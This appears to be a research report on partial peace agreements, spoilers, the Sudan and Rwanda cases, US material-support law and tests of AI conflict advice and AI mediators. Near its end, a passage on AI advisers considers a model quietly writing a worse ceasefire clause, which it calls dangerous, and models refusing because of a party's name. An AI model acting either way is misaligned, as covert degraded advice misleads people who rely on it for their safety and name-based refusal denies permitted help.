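In *Partial Peace*, Nilsson (2008) tested whether peace usually survives without a rejecting party, using 82 peace agreements from 40 internal conflicts after the Cold War. Some agreements included every rebel group that had been fighting, and others left at least one out. Nilsson followed the agreements until the end of 2004 and counted peace as broken when fighting between the government and a rebel group killed at least 25 people in a year.

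Nilsson measured peace in two ways. Signatory peace lasts until the government and a group that signed fight each other again. Overall peace ends as soon as the government fights any group, whether or not it signed. In Colombia, the rebel group EPL signed an agreement in 1991 and did not return to the level of fighting that Nilsson counts until 2004, so signatory peace lasted 13 years. Overall peace failed immediately because the FARC and the ELN had not signed and kept fighting.

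The analysis uses a Cox model, a standard way to study how long something lasts. At each point after the signing, it compares the agreements that fail with those that are still holding, and estimates how much a feature such as exclusion raises or lowers the risk of failure. The result is a hazard ratio, where 1 means no difference, 2 means twice the risk, and 0.5 means half the risk. Nilsson also controlled for other influences, including how deadly the war had been and whether peacekeepers were present.

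The ranges in this table follow from Nilsson's published test statistics, and show roughly which values the data can't rule out:

| Comparison | Hazard ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories fight each other: a group left out, compared with all included | 0.75 | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| Anyone fights: a group left out, compared with all included | 1.84 | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| A group fights: non-signatory, compared with signatory | 2.00 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
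| A signatory fights: an excluded group still fighting, compared with none | 1.05 | 0.4 to 2.7 |

Leaving a group out of the agreement raised the risk to overall peace by 84%. But Nilsson found no sign that leaving a group out made the signatories more likely to fight each other, even when the excluded group kept fighting. A separate, rougher calculation put the expected length of peace at about eight years for a group that had signed and two for one that had not.

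The finding about signatories is uncertain because only 33 signatory groups returned to war in that part of the analysis, and the range in the last row runs up to 2.7. The data are consistent with fighting by outsiders having no effect on the signatories' risk of returning to war, but also with it doubling that risk. The overall result is somewhat fragile too, since it is no longer statistically significant when Nilsson accounts for the number of parties in a different way.

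#### Why both results can be true

Suppose two rebel groups, X and Y, decide independently whether to fight. A group that signs has a 20% chance of going back to war, and a group left out has a 60% chance of fighting on. If both sign, the chance that the country stays at peace is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If only X signs, the chance is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%. Excluding Y halves the chance of overall peace but doesn't make X more likely to fight.

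Nilsson argues that X behaves this way because it knew, when it signed, which parties had not. Say X expects to get 0.5 from war and 0.6 from the agreement, and expects attacks by Y to reduce the agreement's value by 0.05. The agreement is still worth 0.55, so X signs. When Y attacks, X learns nothing new, so it has no reason to change its mind.

If X expects Y's attacks to reduce the agreement's value by 0.15, to 0.45, X never signs, and the failed negotiation doesn't appear among the 82 agreements. Because of this selection problem, the data include only agreements that the signatories thought could survive without the missing groups. A mediator can't use them to predict what would happen if it pushed reluctant parties into a deal that they think is too dangerous. Some groups had also stopped fighting before they signed, and might have stayed at peace without an agreement. Nilsson notes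 that to find out whether a partial agreement is better than none, researchers would have to include the conflicts that never produced one.

The results still give mediators a reason to continue when one group refuses. In the Philippines, the rebel group MNLF kept to its 1996 agreement while the MILF and Abu Sayyaf fought on. In Burundi, three groups that signed in 2000 stayed at peace although two others kept fighting. The MILF eventually signed an agreement in 2014, and Burundi's largest holdout, the CNDD-FDD, did so in 2003. A partial agreement can be a step toward a wider one, which is a good reason to write it so that other groups can join later.

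### How an attack can break an agreement

An excluded group that keeps fighting does not always threaten the agreement. Andrew Reiter's book *Fighting over Peace* (2016) studied 300 civil war agreements signed since the early 1990s. According to the summary in Nascimento's *Peace Processes and the Role of Spoilers* (2018), Reiter found that parties use spoiling as a bargaining tool when their other methods of undermining a process have failed. Governments and armies do it as well as rebels, and not all of them are extremists. Reiter concludes that spoiling seriously threatens an agreement only in specific circumstances and can even strengthen peace in the long run.

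Northern Ireland may be an example of peace holding without the rejecting party. In August 1998 the Real IRA, a splinter group that rejected the Good Friday Agreement, killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh. Sinn Féin condemned the attack, public anger turned against the bombers, and the agreement survived.

In *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter use game theory to ask why extremist attacks wreck some peace processes and not others. In their model, a government has negotiated a deal with moderates on the other side but doesn't know whether they intend to keep it. Extremists on the moderates' side attack because they want the deal to fail. Sincere moderates try to stop them, while insincere ones may let them go ahead. The government can't see how hard the moderates tried to prevent the attack, and must decide whether it still trusts them enough to carry out the deal.

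In a made-up example, the government is 70% sure that the moderates are sincere, and the extremists always try to attack. If the moderates are strong, an attempt succeeds 20% of the time when they are sincere and 80% of the time when they aren't. A successful attack then lowers the government's trust to 0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 37%. If the moderates are weak, they can't do much to stop attacks even when they try, so attempts succeed 70% of the time when they are sincere and 80% when they aren't. A successful attack then lowers the government's trust only to about 67%.

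| | Trust before | Trust after an attack | Trust if no attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong moderates | 70% | 37% | 90% |
| Weak moderates | 70% | 67% | 78% |

If the government stands to lose as much from trusting insincere moderates as it gains from a deal with sincere ones, it needs to be more than 50% sure that the moderates are sincere. It abandons the deal with the strong moderates and keeps the deal with the weak ones. Kydd and Walter's main finding is therefore that extremists are most likely to succeed when the side they attack believes that the other side's moderates are strong. They discuss the Israeli–Palestinian peace process as an example.

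Mediators usually want strong partners that can get their followers to accept a deal. Strong moderates earn more trust when there is no violence, but a single bombing can do them a lot of harm because they have a reputation for control.

*The Strategies of Terrorism*, by the same two researchers, argues that extremists resort to spoiling when relations between the two sides are improving. Iranian radicals took American hostages in Tehran in 1979 three days after Iran's moderate prime minister had met the US national security adviser. Extremists have less reason to attack a deal they expect to fail anyway. Suppose they always try to attack when the moderates are sincere, but only a quarter of the time when they aren't. For strong moderates, the chance of a successful attack is then 20% whether or not they are sincere, because a quarter of 80% is also 20%. After an attack, the government should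 still be 70% sure that they are sincere, as it was before.

#### What an AI adviser should not infer

An AI adviser that follows the news from a war will see frequent attacks, and it would be wrong to treat each one as a sign that the attacker's side doesn't want peace. The leaders at the table may not have ordered or allowed an attack by one faction, and a report that "the rebels" bombed a market may hide the fact that the group responsible opposes the talks. An attack also doesn't show that the process is failing, since extremists may have struck because it was going well. If Reiter is right, even the attackers may want better terms rather than an endless war.

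The adviser should compare how likely the attack would have been if the leaders were sincere with how likely it would have been if they weren't. This depends largely on what the leaders could have prevented, so the adviser should check whether they controlled the area and whether anyone had warned them. It should also check whether they arrested people afterwards at some risk to themselves. The leaders' own account isn't enough, because insincere leaders also have good reason to claim they were too weak to stop the attack.

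A mediator can prepare for attacks by having both sides discuss early on which armed groups each of them controls and agree to investigate attacks together. The government is then less likely to expect more of the moderates than they can deliver. Extremists will still attempt attacks, but the government will have fewer doubts about the moderates for them to exploit.

### The truce proposals for Sudan

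Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have been at war since April 2023. In September 2025 the Quad (the United States, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates) proposed that the two sides stop fighting for three months to let aid in. A permanent ceasefire would come next, and civilians would take over the government after a transition of nine months. The RSF agreed to a truce on 6 November. The army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, rejected the mediators' proposal later that month.

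Burhan called the US plan the "worst yet". According to AFP's *Sudan's RSF declares truce after army rejects US plan* (2025), he said the plan would eliminate the armed forces and leave the RSF where it was, and that the Quad was biased as long as the Emirates belonged to it. UN investigators and others have accused the Emirates of arming the RSF, which the Emirates deny. An Emirati minister in turn accused Burhan of "consistently obstructive behaviour".

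Dabanga's *RSF accepts Quartet ceasefire terms as Sudan's army digs in* reports that the RSF said it had accepted the terms to address the war's humanitarian consequences and protect civilians. But it had captured El-Fasher only weeks earlier, and a truce would have let it keep what it had taken. On 24 November the RSF declared its own three-month ceasefire. A day later the army said it had repelled an RSF attack on a base in West Kordofan, according to DW. Accepting a truce commits a party to little if it can go on fighting, and AFP notes that both sides had broken every earlier ceasefire.

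#### An answer that was neither yes nor no

In June 2026 the United States proposed a 90-day truce with limited RSF withdrawals under a UN-led mechanism. The Jerusalem Post's *RSF must withdraw from Sudan under US's peace plan, Sudan army says* describes documents in which the army-led government accepted most of the proposal but insisted that the RSF leave every city it had occupied since 11 May 2023. The US envoy, Massad Boulos, first told the Security Council that Sudan had rejected the plan, then wrote that he was "extremely pleased" that Burhan had apparently accepted it.

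An AI adviser that had to record the answer as yes or no would also have got it wrong. An adviser should list the terms a party accepts, the terms it refuses and what it wants instead. Here, that list would have shown a dispute about how far the RSF had to withdraw, which mediators can work on.

By October the army's position sounded harder. Burhan's adviser Amjad Farid said that Washington had ignored the government's amendments, above all its demand for an internationally monitored RSF withdrawal from urban areas. The Jerusalem Post's *US's Massad Boulos proposes 90-day Sudan-RSF ceasefire* also reports his warning that the plan could divide Sudan as Libya is divided, and his objection that it would preserve a political future for the RSF. Later that month the foreign ministry said that a truce would let the RSF rearm and redeploy. It wanted talks to follow the Jeddah Declaration, which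 both sides had signed in May 2023. allAfrica's *Sudan Warns Against Exploiting Humanitarian Armistice to Impose Political Conditions* (2026) cites Sudanese diplomats who said that a new American proposal for a one-month truce had no arrangements for withdrawals and no clear way to monitor the ceasefire. If so, the fear of rearmament was reasonable. Garowe Online's *Sudanese Army Rejects Ethiopian Proposal to End the War in Sudan* (2026) reports that the army also turned down an Ethiopian proposal in late November.

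These objections point to different motives. The fear that the RSF would rearm reflects a commitment problem, which monitors and a phased withdrawal might ease. The objection to any political role for the RSF is harder to meet and suggests that the army may want victory. Burhan may also be protecting the army's power, since the Quad's plan would have kept both forces out of government after the war.

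#### Why the train can't leave without the army

The departing-train strategy is of little use in Sudan. The army is one of the two main forces in the war and runs the government, so no ceasefire can work without it. The RSF's one-sided truce achieved little. Outside backers are also less helpful than they were in Cambodia, where China and Thailand came to support the election. Egypt and Saudi Arabia support Sudan's army while also trying to mediate. Without a general truce, outsiders can still take more modest steps, such as negotiating safe passage for aid convoys or trying to reduce the flow of weapons to both sides.

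The Emirates left the Quad on 2 December 2026. Xinhua's *UAE announces immediate withdrawal from Quad on Sudan* (2026) reports that they said the group had not fully agreed on their priorities, which included an immediate and unconditional ceasefire. Sudan's foreign ministry welcomed the decision and said it could now engage more positively with the other members. A spokesman for the RSF's parallel government called it a major loss. The truce plan remains stalled. allAfrica's *Sudan Welcomes UAE Exit From Group Seeking to End Country's Civil War* (2026) reports that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, still wants a 90-day humanitarian truce, through the Quad or outside it.

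The Emirati exit from the Quad lets mediators test one of the army's reasons for refusing a truce. Burhan had called the Quad biased as long as the Emirates belonged to it, and that objection no longer applies. If the United States now offers a truce with monitors and a timetable for withdrawals, and the army still refuses, neither bias nor fear of rearmament explains the refusal very well.

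## When should a mediator withdraw or refuse its help?

Mediators who keep getting refusals, as the American envoy has in Sudan, may start to think about leaving. They can stop helping in three ways:

- end the whole process, so that every party loses it
- stop working with one party and carry on with the others
- decline a single request and keep working with the party that made it

UN mediators will not endorse an amnesty for genocide or war crimes, but they can go on negotiating with a party that demands one. Ending the whole process does far more damage than refusing a single demand, because the parties that kept their promises lose the process too. In 1994 the UN threatened to end the process in Rwanda.

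### Rwanda, 1993–1994

Rwanda's population was about 85% Hutu and 14% Tutsi, according to the United Nations' *Historical Background*. A small Hutu elite around President Habyarimana had run the country for two decades. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel force of mostly Tutsi exiles, attacked from Uganda. About 10,000 people died before the government and the RPF signed the Arusha accords in August 1993, after 14 months of mediation led by Tanzania.

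The accords promised a shared transitional government and gave the RPF half the officers' posts and 40% of the other places in a merged army. This reassured the RPF but angered Hutu extremists in the army and the government, who had rallied around the CDR party. The United States and France wanted to include the CDR in the process, but the RPF vetoed any role for it in the new government because the CDR believed in ethnic supremacy and, in the RPF's view, was not an independent party.

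In Stedman's view, the accords' one major flaw was that they had no plan for dealing with the CDR. The signatories counted on a strong UN force to neutralise the extremists. In September a joint delegation asked for 4,260 soldiers, but the UN planned for about 2,500. An independent inquiry for the UN later found that the Security Council had also dropped the secretary-general's proposal that the force help recover illegal weapons. So when the peace process went ahead without the CDR, nobody had the means to protect it from the party.

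#### Habyarimana stalls

The new government was due to take office in January 1994, but the parties postponed it to February, then to late March, and then to April. Human Rights Watch reports that Habyarimana kept reopening the terms, demanding ministries for friendly factions of other parties and a seat in the transitional assembly for the CDR. Above all, he wanted to secure just over a third of the assembly's votes, enough to block an impeachment that could have left him open to prosecution for past crimes.

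The CDR had not signed the accords, but it now signed a code of conduct to enter the assembly. allAfrica's *Rwanda*, an account sympathetic to the RPF, argues that the CDR had kept its ideology. The RPF still refused to let the CDR in.

Habyarimana was one of several obstacles. The secretary-general's March report to the Security Council, the United Nations' *Segundo informe del Secretario General sobre la Mision de Asistencia* (1994), records that Tanzania's visiting foreign minister blamed the delay mainly on a split in the Liberal Party and also criticised the RPF for rejecting a compromise over that party's seats. In February most of the party leaders had agreed to start the new institutions and let the Liberals join later, but Habyarimana's party insisted on settling every dispute first, which meant that any one dispute could hold up everyone else.

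#### The January warning

On 11 January Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN force, sent UN headquarters in New York a warning from an informant, a senior trainer in the Interahamwe, the militia of Habyarimana's party. The informant said the militia had trained 1,700 men, who were now spread around Kigali, the capital. His superiors had ordered him to register all the Tutsi in the city, and he suspected that they planned to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He also described a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its troops.

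The informant offered to reveal a weapons cache if the UN protected his family, and Dallaire planned to raid it within 36 hours. UN headquarters forbade the raid, which it considered beyond the force's mandate, and refused to protect the informant. It told Dallaire and Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, the head of the mission, to take the information to Habyarimana. Habyarimana denied knowing about the militia's activities and promised to investigate, but he never reported back. The president of his party reportedly responded by having weapons distributed faster.

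The informant had also said that Habyarimana did not fully control his own party, and that fighting might start again if the political deadlock ended. American officials believed there was no split between Habyarimana and the extremists, and assumed his followers would accept the new government if he installed it.

#### The threat to leave

Three days after Dallaire's warning, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali told Habyarimana by telephone that the UN would have to leave unless there was progress. Habyarimana replied that this would be a disaster for his country. On 1 March Boutros-Ghali told Habyarimana's envoy that the force could be gone within 15 days. The inquiry's records show that the withdrawal strategy began more than two months before late March, the date Stedman gives.

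On 31 March Rwandan human rights groups and other organisations asked the UN Security Council to keep the force and strengthen it. A withdrawal, they wrote, "would be interpreted as abandoning the civilian population to the worst of calamities". Boutros-Ghali recommended a six-month extension. On 5 April the Council granted less than four months in *Resolution 909 (1994)*. It planned a review within six weeks if the new institutions were still not in place, and made further support depend on the parties carrying out the accords fully and promptly.

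The next day, at a summit in Tanzania, Habyarimana agreed to install the new government. That evening someone shot down his plane as it was about to land in Kigali. Human Rights Watch found possible motives among the RPF, the moderate opposition and Habyarimana's own circle, but could not establish who did it.

The Presidential Guard put up roadblocks within an hour. Soldiers and militias killed the prime minister and most of the other moderate Hutu leaders, and began to kill Tutsi throughout the country. Soldiers also murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew its contingent, as the informant had said the plotters intended. On 21 April the UN Security Council voted unanimously to shrink the force.

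### Why the threat had opposite effects

The threat worked on Habyarimana because he wanted the UN to stay. Suppose installing the new government is worth 5 to him, stalling while keeping the UN is worth 6, and losing the UN is worth 2. Without a threat, he stalls. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that stalling will drive the UN out, stalling is worth only 4, so he installs the government.

Now suppose the CDR valued the new government at 0, delay at 5, and the UN's departure at 8. The same 50% chance that the UN would leave raises the value of delay from 5 to 6.5. A more believable threat would have put more pressure on Habyarimana, but it would also have given the CDR more reason to delay.

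When Habyarimana gave in, the CDR faced the outcome it liked least. Human Rights Watch points out that under the new government some extremists would have lost their posts and the RPF would have gained the interior ministry, which controlled the local officials who later helped organise the killing. The extremists therefore had a reason to strike before the government took office, and the UN had done little to make an attack harder.

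Stedman writes that the threat gave the CDR a "green light". That may be too strong, since the extremists had been preparing for months and might have acted anyway. But the threat did nothing to deter them, and it showed them how little the UN was willing to risk in Rwanda. Stedman thinks only a very different strategy might have prevented the genocide. It would have needed a larger force to protect Habyarimana, the moderates and the RPF, as well as credible threats against the extremists and action to reduce their ability to attack. A mediator could not have provided any of this, but before pressing Habyarimana to install the new government, it could have asked who would protect that government on its first day.

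Once the genocide in Rwanda began, there was a strong case for ending political talks with the people responsible. But outside governments kept pursuing negotiations with the interim government, and according to the Human Rights Watch account, major donors never publicly threatened to deny future aid to a government guilty of genocide. The interim government's representative also continued to occupy the Security Council seat that Rwanda held that year. UN officers still had to negotiate with army and militia leaders to get trapped civilians out, but they could do that without offering those leaders a place in a future government.

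### When withdrawal can work

Stedman concludes from Rwanda and Mozambique that threatening to leave suits only a narrow set of cases, though such a threat briefly got RENAMO moving in Mozambique. All the parties must be about equally at fault, and every spoiler must be a limited one that wants the settlement to succeed. The parties must also believe the threat, so the outsiders overseeing the peace process have to seem indifferent to whether the war ends. If one party would be glad to see the outsiders go, the threat gives that party a veto over the process.

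A mediator can check this by asking what each party, including those outside the talks, would do the day after the mediator left. If any would attack, the mediator should not threaten to leave until someone can protect the likely victims. The same question shows why an AI mediator should not automatically suspend talks after a ceasefire violation, since any group that wanted to end the talks could do so by firing a few shells.

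A mediator's threat to withdraw is also weaker than a peacekeeping force's, because a party that dislikes one mediator can often find another. Sudan's war, for example, has attracted several mediators. The threat is likely to influence the parties only if they value this particular mediator or the other possible mediators agree not to take over.

Sometimes a mediator should leave, for example when a party uses each round of talks to move its troops into position and nobody can stop it. The United Nations also advises mediators who can no longer be impartial to hand over to someone else. In either case, the mediator should first find out what else depends on the talks. If the parties' delegates also arrange aid convoys or prisoner exchanges, someone has to keep that channel open. It also helps if the mediator names a condition for returning that one hostile group can't prevent the others from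 meeting.

### What the law forbids

A mediator may be willing to help a party but have no legal right to. American law is particularly important for AI because several leading developers are American companies.

#### Material support

It is a crime in the United States to knowingly give "material support or resources" to a group that the government has listed as a foreign terrorist organisation. The definition, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), covers "any property, tangible or intangible, or service". This includes training and "expert advice or assistance" as well as money and weapons, but not medicine or religious materials. At the start of its opinion, the Court notes that Congress had found such groups so tainted by their crimes that any contribution to them furthers those crimes.

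The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights group, wanted to work with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was then fighting Turkey. According to *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact*, it proposed to train PKK members to use international law to resolve disputes, teach them how to petition bodies such as the UN, and campaign for Turkey's Kurds. It argued that the US ban on material support for terrorist groups was too vague and violated its freedom of speech and association. The Supreme Court rejected these arguments by six votes to three, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*.

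The majority reasoned that even help intended to promote peace can free a group's resources for violence, as EBSCO's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* explains. Chief Justice John Roberts also wrote that the PKK could use peaceful negotiation to buy time, lull its opponents and prepare new attacks. This fairly describes an inside spoiler, but only some groups that negotiate fit that description, and the law makes no exception for the others.

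The Court did not ban all contact. People may still speak independently in favour of a listed group, and membership alone is not material support. The secretary of state, with the attorney general's agreement, can also approve training or expert advice that a group could not use for terrorism. It is less certain whether a private mediator who carries messages or suggests wording provides a "service". The Charity & Security Network, an American group that defends nonprofits, reads the ruling as prohibiting a wide range of peacebuilding work. The ACLU objects in *Supreme Court Rules "Material Support" Law Can Stand* that the ruling obstructs people who try to persuade armed groups to give up violence. It had filed a brief for several organisations, including the Carter Center, the peace foundation of former president Jimmy Carter.

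#### Sanctions and arrest warrants

Sanctions cover many people who are not on any terrorist list. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned both Burhan and the leader of the RSF in Sudan, and American diplomats kept negotiating with both sides. A private organisation has less freedom, because US sanctions generally prohibit services as well as payments unless the Treasury licenses them.

Security Council Resolution 2664, adopted in December 2022, made a general exception to the UN's asset freezes for the money, goods and services that aid organisations need to deliver humanitarian assistance or support basic human needs. It does not mention mediation, so it may cover a negotiation over an aid convoy but probably not one over cabinet seats. The US Treasury went further that month by issuing general licences that cover nonprofits' conflict resolution work, but these licences do not remove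 the risk of prosecution under the material-support law.

Under separate UN rules, officials should limit contact with anyone under an International Criminal Court arrest warrant to what their essential work strictly requires. A UN mediator may therefore meet a wanted commander to negotiate a ceasefire, but should avoid ceremonies and courtesy calls. These rules do not bind a private company. If the UN itself used an AI mediator, it would have to decide whether a long exchange of messages counts as contact. It would be sensible to assume so, because the commander is dealing with the UN either way.

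#### How the rules apply to an AI company

If a listed group asks a commercial AI model to help it draft a ceasefire proposal, the peaceful purpose is no defence under *Holder*. An American company that knows who the user is and lets the model give tailored advice is taking a serious legal risk.

Several points remain unsettled. Under the statute, advice is "expert" if it draws on specialised knowledge, but nobody knows how a court would apply that to a model's output. A company must also act knowingly, but the user may be anonymous, or the model may receive information during a conversation that no employee has seen. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies were not liable for an Islamic State attack merely because the group had used services open to everyone. That was a civil case under a different provision, so it offers an AI company only limited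 reassurance.

A human mediator who uses AI to analyse a listed group's public statements faces less risk, because the company is serving the mediator instead of the group. The risk grows if the mediator passes the advice on to the group. An AI mediator in direct contact with the group would face the most risk, and its operator should get official permission before the first conversation.

### Should an AI system refuse?

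Developers also set their own rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using its services for "terrorism or violence". Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bans material support for organisations associated with terrorism or violent extremism. Google's policy of December 2024 bans facilitating terrorism or violent extremism, but allows exceptions when the public benefit outweighs the harm. These rules are easy to apply to a request for bomb-making instructions, but harder to apply when a rebel movement that no government has listed as terrorist wants help with a power-sharing clause.

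A developer that refuses the rebels may be helping their enemy, so it can't assume that refusing is neutral. Governments at war use violence too, and officials such as Dmitriev already consult AI on peace terms. If only one side gets good advice, that side is likely to get better terms, and the other has more reason to distrust any agreement. This doesn't oblige a developer to advise every party, and the law may forbid it.

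#### The case for refusing

The best argument for refusing is that good negotiating advice can help a party that has no intention of settling. Such a party could stall the talks, and it could also use a model to find loopholes in a monitoring plan or work out how long a truce it needs to rearm. Human advisers could provide the same help, but a small armed group may not have any.

People also object that helping an armed group gives it legitimacy. The objection is strong when an AI mediator openly treats the group as a party to the talks, especially if the UN or a government runs the system. It is weaker when the group consults an AI adviser privately, unless the group boasts about it.

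#### The case for helping

Refusing to help can remove a way to end the war. RENAMO needed outside help to become a political party, and a movement that has only fought may not know how to write a proposal that its enemy could accept. The members most likely to ask for such help may also be the ones who want to settle, so refusing them could strengthen the hard-liners.

Much can depend on a single member of an armed group, as the case of the informant in Kigali shows. He belonged to one of the most dangerous organisations in Rwanda and trained its killers, yet he opposed the extermination of the Tutsi and wanted protection for his family. A model that refused everyone connected with an armed group would turn away a person like him, and could also turn away someone the group was holding by force.

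Another common argument against refusal is that the group will use an unrestricted model instead, such as one it can download and run itself. If that model is just as good, refusal prevents no harm, but it also doesn't deprive the group of help with ending the conflict. A stronger version of the argument is that an unrestricted model would help with an attack as readily as with a ceasefire, while a well-designed one would help only with the ceasefire. That is a reason to keep the group talking to the well-designed model, provided it can tell the two kinds of request apart.

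#### Declining the request instead of the party

Where the law allows a choice, an AI adviser should usually decline particular requests and keep helping with the rest. It can explain how ceasefires work, draft a proposal or suggest what the other side might accept. It should not choose targets, hide weapons from inspectors or calculate the best moment to break a truce.

Many requests are neither clearly acceptable nor clearly harmful. Suppose a movement asks for a 90-day truce that lets both armies move freely. It may want to bring in food or to prepare an offensive. The adviser can draft a truce with monitored supply routes and limits on moving heavy weapons, which would let food through and make an offensive harder to prepare. If the movement then asks to remove only the monitoring, the adviser has a good reason to stop helping with that clause. The request alone doesn't prove that the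 movement plans to attack, because a frightened party may also have reasons to resist monitors.

When the adviser declines, it should say so openly and explain what it can still do. Quietly giving worse advice would be more dangerous, because a party might rely for its safety on a ceasefire clause that the adviser had deliberately written badly. If someone's life may be at risk, the adviser should also refer that person to people who can protect them, since a model cannot.

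Developers can test whether their models behave this way by sending the same requests in the name of a government, an unlisted rebel movement and a listed group. In half the requests, the party could seek help with a real settlement, and in the other half, cover for an attack. A model that refuses mainly because of the name is applying a blacklist. The law may require that for the listed group, but the model should answer the other two according to what they ask for.

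## How do AI systems handle disputes in which a party will not settle?

When a model agrees to help, its advice still has to be good enough to act on. Researchers have tested this by grading models' advice on real conflicts and by putting AI mediators into simulated disputes. Hardly any of these tests included a party with a good reason to prefer no deal, so the results apply more to difficult negotiations than to parties that want to keep fighting.

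### Advice on real conflicts

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT) is an international organisation that works on negotiations and political transitions. In its first evaluation of AI advice, *AI on the Frontline*, Freeman and Bussemaker (2025) gave six popular chatbots three requests for help based on situations in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. In the Mexican case, a Jesuit priest in Michoacán wants to arrange discreet talks with a local cartel. In the Syrian case, a Kurdish moderate is taking part in a dialogue in Aleppo.

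Each model gave a single reply on 26 June 2025, and two teams of five IFIT researchers graded it by asking whether the model did ten things:

- checked the facts of the conflict before giving advice
- checked who the user was and what they wanted
- put results ahead of ideology, for example by separating essential aims from desirable ones
- raised the possibility that negotiation was not the best path
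- acknowledged trade-offs
- disclosed the risks of its suggestions
- encouraged the user to see the other side's perspective
- put local leaders and local knowledge first
- suggested supporting measures, such as legal incentives or coercion to gain leverage
- considered what should happen in which order

A "strong yes" scored 10 points, a "yes" 5, a "no" 0, and a "strong no" −5. A model rated "yes" on everything would score 50 out of 100, which IFIT treats as the pass mark.

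The models averaged 26.7, and the best, Google's Gemini, scored 37.8. They almost never asked questions first, and averaged 0.2 out of 10 for checking the facts. They did better on disclosing risks, at 3.9, but according to IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities Press Release* (2025), they still often proposed high-risk actions without adequate warnings, so a priest who approaches a cartel on such advice could be killed.

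#### Can better instructions fix it?

A month later, Bussemaker and Freeman (2025), in *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities*, repeated the Syrian and Mexican cases. They began each request with an extra paragraph instructing the model to ask about the facts and the user's goals, warn of risks, offer "if…then" options and consider whether negotiation was the right approach. The average rose to 44.1, and two models passed. In August 2026, IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reported a new round of tests using all three original cases and newer models from the same six developers. The average was 37.1, and no model passed.

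| Model | June 2025 | July 2025, with extra instructions (two cases) | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 25 | 60 | 47 |
| Claude | 22 | 27 | 42 |
| Grok | 32 | 40 | 42 |
| DeepSeek | 21 | 50 | 32 |
| Gemini | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| Mistral | 23 | 44 | 30 |
| **Average** | **27** | **44** | **37** |

On the two cases that appeared both times, the instructions raised scores by an average of 14.6 points. The difference between the two overall averages overstates this gain, because only the first includes the Sudanese case. The extra paragraph also came from the grading criteria, so it in effect told the models how they would be graded.

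The scoring can also penalize a reply that only asks questions, because such a reply may earn few points for sequencing, trade-offs or local leadership. Yet a mediator who knows little about a conflict should ask questions before suggesting anything. In the second round, Claude asked only questions in the Mexican case, and Gemini did the same in the Syrian one. Bussemaker and Freeman acknowledge that both models followed the instructions correctly and scored lower as a result. Grading a whole conversation instead of one reply would fix this.

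#### When negotiation may not be the answer

When a party rejects settlement, the most important criterion is whether the model raises the possibility that negotiation is not the best path. With the extra instructions, models averaged 2.2 out of 10 on it, their lowest score on any criterion. This was worse than in the first round, even though the instructions explicitly told them to consider alternatives. Bussemaker and Freeman say this is probably because models that began with questions gave fewer full recommendations. Even so, a priest who asks how to talk to a cartel will probably get advice on doing that, with no suggestion that negotiation may not be the best path.

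Stedman found much the same habit in human negotiators, who tend to assume that every position is negotiable. A cartel may well have reason to prefer no deal, since it makes its money from crime. But no cartel replied to the models' suggestions, so IFIT's tests can't show what a model would do after the first refusal.

### AI mediators and angry people

Experiments with live disputes can show what happens after a refusal. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 Americans each played an online seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey. OpenAI's GPT-4o played a buyer who thought the seller had sent the wrong shirt. The two sides had posted bad reviews of each other, and they argued over a refund, the reviews and who should apologise.

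Some pairs had no mediator, some had an untrained person recruited online, and some had an AI mediator. For pairs with an AI mediator, a small model rated how much the dispute needed help on a scale of 1 to 10 after every message. If the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message to both sides. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away.

| | Disputes | Ended in a walkout |
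|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | 55 | 47.3% |
| No mediator | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human mediator | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that the AI could have reduced walkouts by as much as 25 percentage points or increased them by as much as 11, compared with no mediator.

The AI calmed sellers down, with negative emotion in their messages falling from 0.24 just before it spoke to 0.18 just after, on a scale from 0 to 1. The human mediators had no significant effect. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Where the two sides cared about different things, and so had more to trade, sellers got better results with the AI than with a human mediator.

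Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side valued each issue, an advantage they would not have in a war. The human mediators earned a bonus only if the parties agreed, which gave them a reason to keep pushing for a deal.

Sellers in this experiment got $3.50 for taking part and up to $3 more for a good deal, but no bonus if either side walked away. More than half the disputes still ended in a walkout, compared with about one in five in an earlier collection of the same dispute between two people. Hale and Gratch had used an AI buyer to produce more disputes that needed a mediator, and the buyer chose to walk away in some of them. Some sellers may also have valued refusing to apologise more than the bonus. Their incentives were still very different from those of a commander who would lose an income and an army by making peace.

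#### Predicting a breakdown

*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) tested GPT-4, an older model, on 1,782 recorded disputes over the same jersey. After each exchange, the model rated how much the dispute needed a mediator, from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.5 for disputes that later broke down and 3.2 for those that ended in a deal. In a separate test, 106 people each compared a message from the model with one from an untrained human mediator, and 71 preferred the model's.

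Hale and colleagues ran 98 new disputes with human mediators and compared when the mediators spoke with when GPT-4o would have spoken. No AI took part in the live disputes. The mediators whose timing was closest to the model's saw 11% of their disputes break down, compared with 29% for the rest. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and it may have arisen because mediators with good judgement agreed with the model more often.

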